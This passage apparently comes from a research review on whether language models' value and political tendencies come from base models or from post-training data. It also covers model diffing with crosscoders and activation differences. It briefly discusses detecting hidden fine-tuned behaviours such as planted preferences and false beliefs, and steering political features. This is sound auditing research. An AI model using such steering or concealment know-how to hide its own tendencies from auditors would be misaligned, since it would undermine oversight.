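Christian and colleagues also report differences on five moral themes, such as a higher ranking for authority words in Llama-based models. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing, which suggests the rankings reflect familiarity with the words more than approval. The p-values below 0.001 for these themes overstate the evidence. Ten models can be divided into groups of four and six in only 210 ways, so shuffling the base labels can't produce a p-value below about 0.005. The tests must have counted answers to different prompts as separate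 observations.

The pretrained models provide better evidence. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns, and found the same split in the pretrained and assistant versions. The difference therefore existed before Google and Meta did any post-training.

### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

To find the largest differences between Llama and Gemma without choosing the words in advance, Christian and colleagues used a result from the theory of reinforcement learning. Suppose that a developer trains a model to earn a high reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_1$. The best possible result is a model $\pi_2$ with

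$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r_{1 \to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The formula applies to almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. It gives the implicit reward, which is the reward that would have turned the first model into the second.

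Used directly, the formula gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. If "Freedom" goes from 5% to 50%, the logarithm is only 2.3. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

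$$\text{MWLR} = \frac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

This mixture-weighted log ratio is 0.63 for "Freedom" in the example and about 0.000000003 for the nonsense token.

In the comparison going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token. The lowest was a pair of asterisks, which makes text bold, and "Love" was second lowest, so the method picked up a difference in formatting as well as in values. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 assistants, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. This is good evidence that the two families differ, though it comes from a single question.

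### How much preference data narrows the gap

The released reward models differed in size, training and base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the 2B Gemma and 3B Llama assistants, using identical data and settings. The gap between the resulting Gemma and Llama reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Training on 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset never closed it. They also trained on four different amounts of data from a second dataset, and about 100,000 pairs were needed to remove most of the gap.

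More data did not always close the gap between models. Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma, and it still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 pairs. A clear gap also remained between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the base model's language ability, which may have preserved its word preferences too.

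Because these runs started from finished assistants, they cannot separate the effects of Google's and Meta's pretraining from those of their post-training. The probabilities in the pretrained versions point to pretraining. The runs do show that training on identical preference data need not erase an initial difference, plausibly because the loss function adjusts the scores of answers in the training pairs, and few pairs are likely to contrast love with freedom.

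The result means that a reward model can inherit a tendency from the company that made its base model, even if that company had no part in training the reward model. A team that builds on Gemma may end up with Google's tendency toward "love", whereas choosing Llama would have given it Meta's tendency toward "freedom".

### Fine-tuning data that sets a model's stance

Bhatia and colleagues compared two fine-tuning datasets on four base models: Llama 3 at 3B and 8B, and Qwen3 at 4B and 8B. This design is also a form of cross-tuning, although they did not analyse it that way. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and collected five answers per question. They then had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

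The fine-tuning datasets were WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. Neither was meant to teach opinions, but the stances in their examples differ widely. Of the WildChat examples related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

The models' answers shifted according to the dataset used for training. On immigration, training the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and almost all of that change came within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The same general pattern appeared in the other three base models.

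The answers in both datasets came from OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 for WildChat and the older text-davinci-003 for Alpaca. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals. A model trained on them may seem to show that its developer values neutrality when it has mostly copied GPT-3.5's refusals. Neither result should be treated as OpenAI's house view, since text from the two OpenAI models pushed the stance in different directions.

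### Preference data with and without a difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets and concluded that this changed their stances little. But the size of the change varied on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. DPO changed support for immigration by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10, while SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the fixed reference copy, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

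To test whether the changes were small because the two answers in a pair are usually similar, the researchers built pairs with opposite stances. They had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one in favour of a position and one against it. One version of the data marked the supportive answer as better, and another marked the opposing answer as better. With DPO, the 3B Llama model's support for immigration rose by 0.53 in the first version, and its opposition rose by 0.46 in the second. The topic and training method were the same as with UltraFeedback, so the contrast between the answers probably caused the larger effect.

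The training method still matters. With the same pairs, SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.15, while PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, left it unchanged. PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But PPO had a large effect in another fine-tuned model, raising opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54.

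The next table uses the paper's detailed results to compare two base models. Both were trained on WildChat and then, with DPO, on the same opposing pairs. The figures are changes in the probability of the stance that the training rewarded.

| Topic | Rewarding support: Llama 3 3B, Qwen3 4B | Rewarding opposition: Llama 3 3B, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.62 |
| Progressive economic policy | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.63, 0.23 |
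| Immigration | 0.53, 0.56 | 0.46, 0.16 |
| Action on climate change | 0.44, 0.37 | 0.57, 0.08 |
| Average of all 11 topics | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.49, 0.23 |

The two models moved about equally far when training rewarded support, but when it rewarded opposition, Llama moved further on all 11 topics and more than twice as far on average. The interaction term $(bt)_{ij}$ captures this difference. If the models had been trained only towards support, the base would have appeared to make no difference. With one model per base, chance or model size could explain some of the gap, but its consistency across topics makes it worth testing again.

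### Training on measured mixtures of opinion

Bhatia and colleagues compared datasets that happened to differ, while Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the difference exactly. They chose questions from OpinionQA, the collection of Pew survey questions described earlier, on which the majorities of two groups of Americans disagree. They found 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for people with more and less education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

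For each pair of groups, the researchers rephrased half of the questions in 25 ways and built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples where the first group's answer was correct ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled answers to a question against each other. Every stage before the last used balanced data.

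Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first or the second group's answer. If $p$ is the first group's share of the training data, the agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and the amplification score is

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p, & p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p), & p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A model that sides with Democrats on 85% of the questions after training on a 70% Democratic mixture has an amplification score of 15 points. Averaged over the eight unequal mixtures between 10% and 90%, the highest possible score is 25 points. These are the results on the questions that the training data covered, averaged over the three pairs of groups:

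| Training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

After SFT alone, the three base models amplify the imbalance by nearly the same amount. After SFT and GRPO, Qwen hardly amplifies it, while Llama and OLMo still do. The training path makes the largest difference overall, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but its effect can depend on the base model.

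Some amplification comes from how Liu and colleagues scored the answers. They counted only the most probable answer. A model that learned a 70% Democratic mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7, but would be scored as giving that answer every time. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all after SFT, but remained above zero. Amplification also mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

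On questions missing from the training data, models still moved towards the more common group, but in 43 of 45 combinations of base model, path and pair of groups, they moved less than the mixture would suggest.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options, and the results raise more doubt about whether the models learned opinions at all. The trend usually reversed too, so that more Democratic training data led to fewer Democratic answers. The models had apparently learned to choose particular option numbers more than they had learned opinions. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to option order, but a study of opinions should not depend on it this heavily. Bhatia and colleagues scored free-text answers, which makes their evidence about stances more convincing, even though they controlled the data less tightly.

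### What later training can undo

Developers often inherit a model with a political lean they want to remove. Liu and colleagues trained 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then trained each one further. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture (40% to 60%) brought every model to an even split. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models little.

The DPO formula explains why. In these experiments, every pair contained both groups' answers, and the mixture determined how often each one counted as better. If training runs to its optimum, the odds that the model favours the first group's answer become

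$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a balanced mixture, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. SFT, by contrast, pulls the odds towards $p/(1-p)$ from any starting point. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so a 60% mixture multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which turns an even split into 98% to 2%. The formula thus also predicts strong amplification after DPO. Bringing odds of 99 to 1 back to even would take a mixture with about 61% opposing answers. Real training may stop short of the optimum, but the researchers did find that strongly one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

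Combining DPO with GRPO made an existing lean harder to remove. Each model family had 11 models. When GRPO came last, no mixture restored an even split for four Llama models, five Qwen models and eight OLMo models. When DPO came last, this was true of three Llama models, seven Qwen models and no OLMo models. The training path that amplified new data least was also poor at correcting an existing lean.

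Two models that give the same answers can also differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues halved the change in weights from the last stage of training in models that sided with Democrats. Models that had sided with Republicans after the first stage switched back on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 1% for models that had leaned Democratic all along. The censorship that returned when Perplexity rounded R1 1776's weights may be a similar case, in which later training suppressed a tendency without removing it.

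### Opinions passed on through unrelated tasks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a lean can spread through distillation. Llama 3.1 8B teacher models with opposite leans answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections, covering common-sense puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. The researchers then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo student models on these answers, none of which concerned the opinion questions.

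The students moved slightly in their teachers' direction. On the questions covered in the teachers' training, agreement scores for the two kinds of teacher differed by 62.8 points. The students' scores differed by 3.6 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 5.6 for OLMo, which is between 2% and 9% of the teachers' gap. The average gap was positive for every student, task collection and training path, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is too small to explain a strong resemblance between two companies' models. It is also a side effect of poor training in at least one case, since the Qwen student's accuracy in mathematics fell from 68.9% to 29.6%.

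Preferences passed from teacher to student through data that did not mention them, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. Here, though, the largest gap was in the OLMo student, not the student from the teacher's own Llama family.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

One explanation is that the traits differ. Reasoning biases and word preferences may develop over trillions of tokens of pretraining, whereas a model can easily learn a stated position on immigration from a few thousand examples. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes form early in pretraining, which fits this explanation.

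But some habits that are not stated positions also come from post-training. Huang and Cai found that a base model's behavior is almost no help in predicting which stories its assistant version will yield to a user on. Word preferences can also change quickly when training targets them directly, although the same kind of preference survived tens of thousands of ordinary comparisons. To check their mixture-weighted formula, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples in which the answer to questions like "What is the best thing ever?" was one of ten words such as "obedience" or "hierarchy". The model then always answered new versions of the question with one of those words.

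The size of the difference between the datasets on the trait explains more, since the studies with the largest differences found the strongest effect of the data. Christian and colleagues trained both base models on identical data, so the data could not make the finished models differ. Itzhak and colleagues used datasets that differ in format and content, but they did not measure how many biased judgements each one contains. Bhatia and colleagues compared a mostly neutral dataset with a mostly supportive one, and Liu and colleagues varied the share of one group's answers from 0% to 100%.

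A ranking of the base model and the training data by their effect on a trait applies only to the bases and datasets that the researchers chose. Suppose two bases differ by 10 points on the trait and two datasets move it 4 points apart, so the base looks more important. If the researchers had used two datasets that move the trait 40 points apart, the data would look more important, although the effect of the base would still be 10 points.

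Bhatia and colleagues' preference data provide the cleanest test of this explanation, because the topic and method stayed the same. DPO changed support for immigration by 0.02 with ordinary pairs and by 0.53 with pairs that took opposite stances.

Differences in training method explain less, since LoRA does not reliably protect the base model's traits. Itzhak and colleagues and Christian and colleagues used it, but so did Liu and colleagues, who found that the data had large effects. The Llama 2 and Mistral models still grouped by base model after full fine-tuning. The total amount of data does not fully explain the results either. Liu and colleagues changed models' answers with 2,500 examples or fewer, and amplification persisted when they mixed in five times as many exam questions. The results seem to depend on how many examples bear on the trait and whether they push it in the same direction.

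None of these four studies ran the most direct test of this for reasoning biases. It would train two base models on each of two datasets that differ only in that one consistently shows anchoring and the other consistently avoids it. If the trained models still grouped by base model rather than by dataset, the kind of trait would matter after all.

Until then, it is reasonable to assume that a base model's tendencies are likely to survive if the post-training data rarely covers them. Two companies that build on the same base model could share a habit that neither chose, and a company that switches to another base model could lose a habit without changing its own data. If a company's training examples repeatedly take one side on a question, they will probably determine the model's answer, at least on questions similar to those examples.

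### Evidence from small open models only

All the new training in these four studies used open models with 11 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments that trained reward models on identical preference data used models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, the stance experiments used 3 to 8 billion, and the opinion mixtures used at most 8 billion, with smaller student models. Only Christian and colleagues' comparisons of existing models include larger ones, up to 27 billion parameters for reward models and 70 billion for the implicit reward. Those comparisons suggest that the difference between Llama and Gemma does not shrink as models get larger, but they can't show how a larger model would respond to new data.

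Leading companies also use far more post-training data and more stages than these experiments did. More data could erase differences between bases, as about 100,000 pairs did for Gemma and Llama, or it could leave them in place if little of it concerns the trait. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as one sign that their result extends to a commercial model. The post concerns safety behaviour in one company's models, so it is still unknown how much the base model and the training data each contribute to political stances or reasoning biases in commercial models.

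## Comparing the internal features of two models

A questionnaire, like a training experiment, can only test a trait that someone has thought to measure. No standard questionnaire would have included a question about how often a model mentions goblins. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that fixed tests miss any behaviour their designers did not expect. In the implicit-reward comparison of Llama and Gemma, the researchers did not choose words in advance, but they still had to choose the question.

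Model diffing is meant to remove that restriction. Researchers run two models on a large, general collection of text and look for systematic differences, without first deciding which traits matter. They can compare the models' outputs or their internal activity. Comparing internal activity might reveal a tendency that has not yet appeared in any answer.

### One dictionary for two models

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3 8B. A single number rarely means much by itself. Researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list, and that an activation is roughly the sum of a few such directions. A model can represent far more concepts than the list has numbers, because only a few concepts matter for any one token.

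A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for these directions. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation by adding up only a few of them. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages on which it is most active. If those passages all concern Hong Kong's political status, the feature probably represents that topic.

Researchers can't directly compare activations from two unrelated models, because each model arranges its directions differently and the lists may differ in length. A crosscoder gets around this by learning one dictionary for both models. On a given token, feature $i$ has a single strength $f_i$ but two directions, $d_i^A$ for model A and $d_i^B$ for model B. The crosscoder reconstructs the two activations as

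$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature. A value near 1 suggests that only model A uses it, and a value near 0 suggests that only model B does.

This design tends to miss features exclusive to one model, which matter most for finding differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that a shared feature helps to reconstruct both models' activations, while an exclusive feature helps with only one. Since the dictionary has limited room, shared features crowd out exclusive ones, and each exclusive feature that remains has to represent more. When they compared two versions of a small Claude model,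 exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated topics.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, set aside part of the dictionary for each model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has three sets of features: $I_A$ for model A alone, $I_B$ for model B alone and $I_S$ for both. Training minimizes the following quantity, summed over all tokens:

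$$\Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing model A's activation from its own features and the shared ones, and the second is the same for model B. The last term is small and brings unused features back into use. The dictionary has 131,072 features, and about 200 are active on a typical token. In the main experiments, each model's reserved set was 5% of the dictionary, or about 6,550 features.

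The design forces every feature in $I_A$ to have zero length in model B. The crosscoder would produce thousands of "exclusive" features even for two identical models, so the number of these features does not measure how much two models differ. Researchers need other evidence that a feature is exclusive.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions, made about 51 exclusive to each of two imaginary models, and generated 800 million pairs of activations. They transformed the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. It usually produced more false positives too,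 which Jiralerspong and Bricken accept because safety auditors can discard a false alarm later but can't recover a feature the method never found. For a claim about a developer, though, an uncaught false alarm is as damaging as a missed feature. Because the artificial concepts were created as simple directions, the test can't show whether real models represent concepts that way.

### Political features in Qwen and Llama

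Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of real models. The first was Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The second was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen. For each pair, they collected 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chatbot conversations. Models can divide the same text into different tokens: "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. So they matched stretches of text and used the activation at the end of each.

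With thousands of features to examine, they had Claude Opus 4.1 describe each one and flag any that might involve harm, bias, censorship or similar concerns. It flagged 251 of Qwen's reserved features and 351 of Llama's. Most concerned general safety topics such as violence or hacking, but a few pointed to differences between the models:

- Qwen had a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.
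- Llama had one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.
- GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and one for identifying itself as ChatGPT.
- DeepSeek's model had its own feature for Communist Party narratives.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features because of earlier work by Rager and colleagues. They had not known about the copyright feature, so it is the best example here of finding a trait that nobody was looking for.

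A feature can be active on a topic without affecting what the model writes about it, so the researchers tested for causal effects by strengthening or weakening features while the models answered questions, which is called steering. Across 30 prompts, changing the Communist Party feature moved Qwen's answers towards or away from the party's positions and had almost no effect on Llama's. Strengthening the American feature made Llama praise the United States more and left Qwen unchanged. But it also made Llama describe the United States when asked to describe Italy, so the feature may partly represent the country as a topic. Other features, including Qwen's for the origins of Covid-19, looked relevant but had no consistent effect on answers.

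To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a feature, steered each model with its own version, and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5:

$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}$$

The main political features scored 5, as did those for copyright and ChatGPT. Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather also scored 5, as did a Qwen feature for leap years. Llama can presumably represent leap years too, so a high score may only mean that the map translated the feature badly. In one example, a feature for floating islands made Llama write about islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat the words "the user". The reserved features scored 5 more often than a standard crosscoder's most exclusive features, which supports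 the new design, but a score of 5 is weak evidence about any single feature.

### Which features reappear in repeated runs

Crosscoder training is partly random, so Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated it for the Llama and Qwen pair. They trained one standard crosscoder and five with reserved features. Three of those five had 5% of their features reserved for each model and differed only in their random seeds. The table shows how many runs each feature appeared in.

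| Feature | Standard (1 run) | 1% or 3% reserved (2 runs) | 5% reserved (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese lending abroad (Qwen) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Covid-19 origins (Qwen) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Communist Party feature appeared in all six runs, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four of the five runs with reserved features. The standard crosscoder's version of the Communist Party feature ranked only 1,898th by exclusivity, so someone reading just the top thousand would have missed it.

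These counts use a loose standard for treating two features as the same. In one run, the "Communist Party alignment" feature responded to Chinese human rights issues and dissent. In another, it responded to authoritarian governments and political oppression, particularly under communist regimes. The run with 3% reserved is counted as finding American exceptionalism because it has a feature for persuasive political rhetoric, particularly strong claims about American politics and achievements. Using the same steering test on every run's version of a feature would show whether the versions have the same effect.

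### Exclusive to a model but not to its developer

A crosscoder of this kind shows how two models differ. If Qwen has a feature that Llama lacks, either could be the unusual one. The comparison doesn't show whether Alibaba's other models have the feature, or whether Google's or Mistral's do.

The ChatGPT feature is not a clear sign of a model's developer, because other companies' models sometimes claim to come from OpenAI too. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) gradually replaced layers of Google's Gemma base model with layers from its chat version. When asked who had trained them, the early hybrids answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The researchers suggest that the base model had picked up this association from its training data.

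Alignment with Communist Party narratives could likewise be a feature of Chinese models in general, and if every Chinese developer's models have it, it isn't Alibaba's house view. Models' judgments of political figures also differed by region, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinese regulations require companies to filter content.

The DeepSeek model shares its base with Qwen3 8B, so its result may not be independent evidence from a second Chinese company. DeepSeek made the model by training that base on reasoning written by its own R1-0528. If the feature comes from the base, Jiralerspong and Bricken have found the same Alibaba trait twice. It could instead come from DeepSeek's text, though tests by Naseh and Rager and their colleagues gave conflicting results on how much of R1's censorship passes to models trained on its output. Researchers could learn more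 by looking for the feature in Qwen's base model and in a DeepSeek model that doesn't descend from Qwen, such as V3.

Architecture could also explain some exclusive features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. It found significantly fewer features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense one. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model and DeepSeek's 8B model is dense, so part of the difference between them may come from architecture rather than from what either company taught its model.

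Including more models would help. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes crosscoders for any number of models. Each model's score is its share of a feature's total length, adjusted for the length of the model's activations. With three models from each of four developers, a feature that all of them use equally would give each model a score of 1/12. A feature specific to one developer would give that developer's three models about 1/3 each and the other nine almost zero.

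Even that result would not show which training data or stage produced the feature, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from. An earlier method in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, separates the effects of the model and the data more clearly. But it needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used between them, which outsiders rarely have.

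### Features that only look exclusive

Crosscoders can report a feature as exclusive when both models have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this problem to the original training method. To keep most features inactive, that method adds a penalty for each feature:

$$\lambda f_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right)$$

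If a concept plays a smaller role in one model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero, even though that model still uses the concept. The penalty also adds the two lengths separately, so it is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive features with the same meaning. The crosscoder may therefore split a shared concept into two exclusive features.

The researchers checked for this by measuring how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains each model's activations. In the simpler version that Dumas and colleagues describe, they find the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits the activations $x_t$ of model $m$ across many tokens $t$:

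$$\beta^m = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\lVert \beta f_t\, d^{\text{chat}} - x_t^m \right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

The ratio $\nu$ should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared one. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, the original method labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most were also present in the base model. Dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features largely fixed this mislabelling.

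Jiralerspong and Bricken used the improved method, but reserving features for each model may bring back part of the problem, because the same concept can appear in both models' sets. They found features for hacking, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety rules in both the Qwen and the Llama sets, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. They regard these pairs as possible false positives. The political features had no counterparts in the other model's set.

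The advantage of reserved features on real models is also uncertain. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 36 crosscoders that had reserved features with 12 standard ones. Both kinds reconstructed activations equally well. Interventions meant to improve tool use in one model also improved it in the other, by an average of 6.1 percentage points with reserved features and 8.9 without. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

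A crosscoder may also miss much of what makes two models behave differently. Dumas and colleagues inserted the differences that their crosscoder had captured into the base Gemma model's activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 60% of the gap between the models' predictions. Inserting only what the crosscoder had failed to capture also closed 60%. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the chat activations minus the base activations closed 88%. Researchers can't subtract the activations of two unrelated models, but the method might work for two teams' forks of one base model.

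### Comparing what the models write

A cheaper way to find unexpected differences is to have a language model read both models' replies. Kempf and colleagues collected two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model list the differences between each pair of replies. They grouped similar differences and had the model summarize each group as a hypothesis, such as "one model uses more tables." A judge model tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

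The alternative they tested passes both sets of replies through a third model and looks for features in that model whose activity differs. Across three comparisons, the two methods produced hypotheses of similar accuracy, and the language model usually described differences in more general terms. Both methods used only the models' outputs, so this was not a test of crosscoders, but a crosscoder should be expected to find something that reading the answers would miss.

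In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both methods showed that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Someone who compared only the newer version with another company's model could have mistaken this recent change for a lasting Google habit.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption never appeared in its replies to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Qwen's censorship could be similarly hard to find from ordinary prompts, since few of them concern Tiananmen Square. A crosscoder can detect a feature from any text that mentions the subject, even if no one asks the model about it.

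For most questions about house views, though, comparing outputs is more practical. It works on Claude, Gemini and other models whose weights are private, while a crosscoder needs the weights of both models. Comparing outputs also makes it easier to include many models from each developer. Interpreting the crosscoder features took Jiralerspong and Bricken about 500,000 queries to Claude in each experiment.

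### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, a much simpler internal comparison can reveal what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 random pieces of web text and calculated the average difference at each of the first five token positions:

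$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h_{n,j}^{\text{ft}} - h_{n,j}^{\text{base}} \right)$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the activation at position $j$ of text $n$, and $N$ is 10,000. The researchers then identified the tokens that this difference makes most likely. One model from the subliminal learning experiments had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, and its top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The preference was visible in the activations even on text unrelated to cats.

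They tested the method on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as giving risky financial advice or believing false facts about baking. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out each model's purpose. When it had the activation differences and could ask up to five questions, it identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. Without the differences, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces were still readable when the researchers used the original base model for comparison, even though the difference then also included all the training that had turned the base model into an assistant.

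The method works because the training examples are so alike. If every example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. When the researchers mixed in unrelated text, the traces faded, and once that text made up half the training data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a crosscoder that is also designed to find the effects of narrow fine-tuning.

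Companies usually post-train their models on a wide range of tasks. When the researchers applied their method to ordinary chat training, they found minimal traces or none. The method could therefore miss a house view that came from broad post-training. If a trace appears, it more likely reflects a late, specialised round of training than the training that shaped the assistant as a whole.
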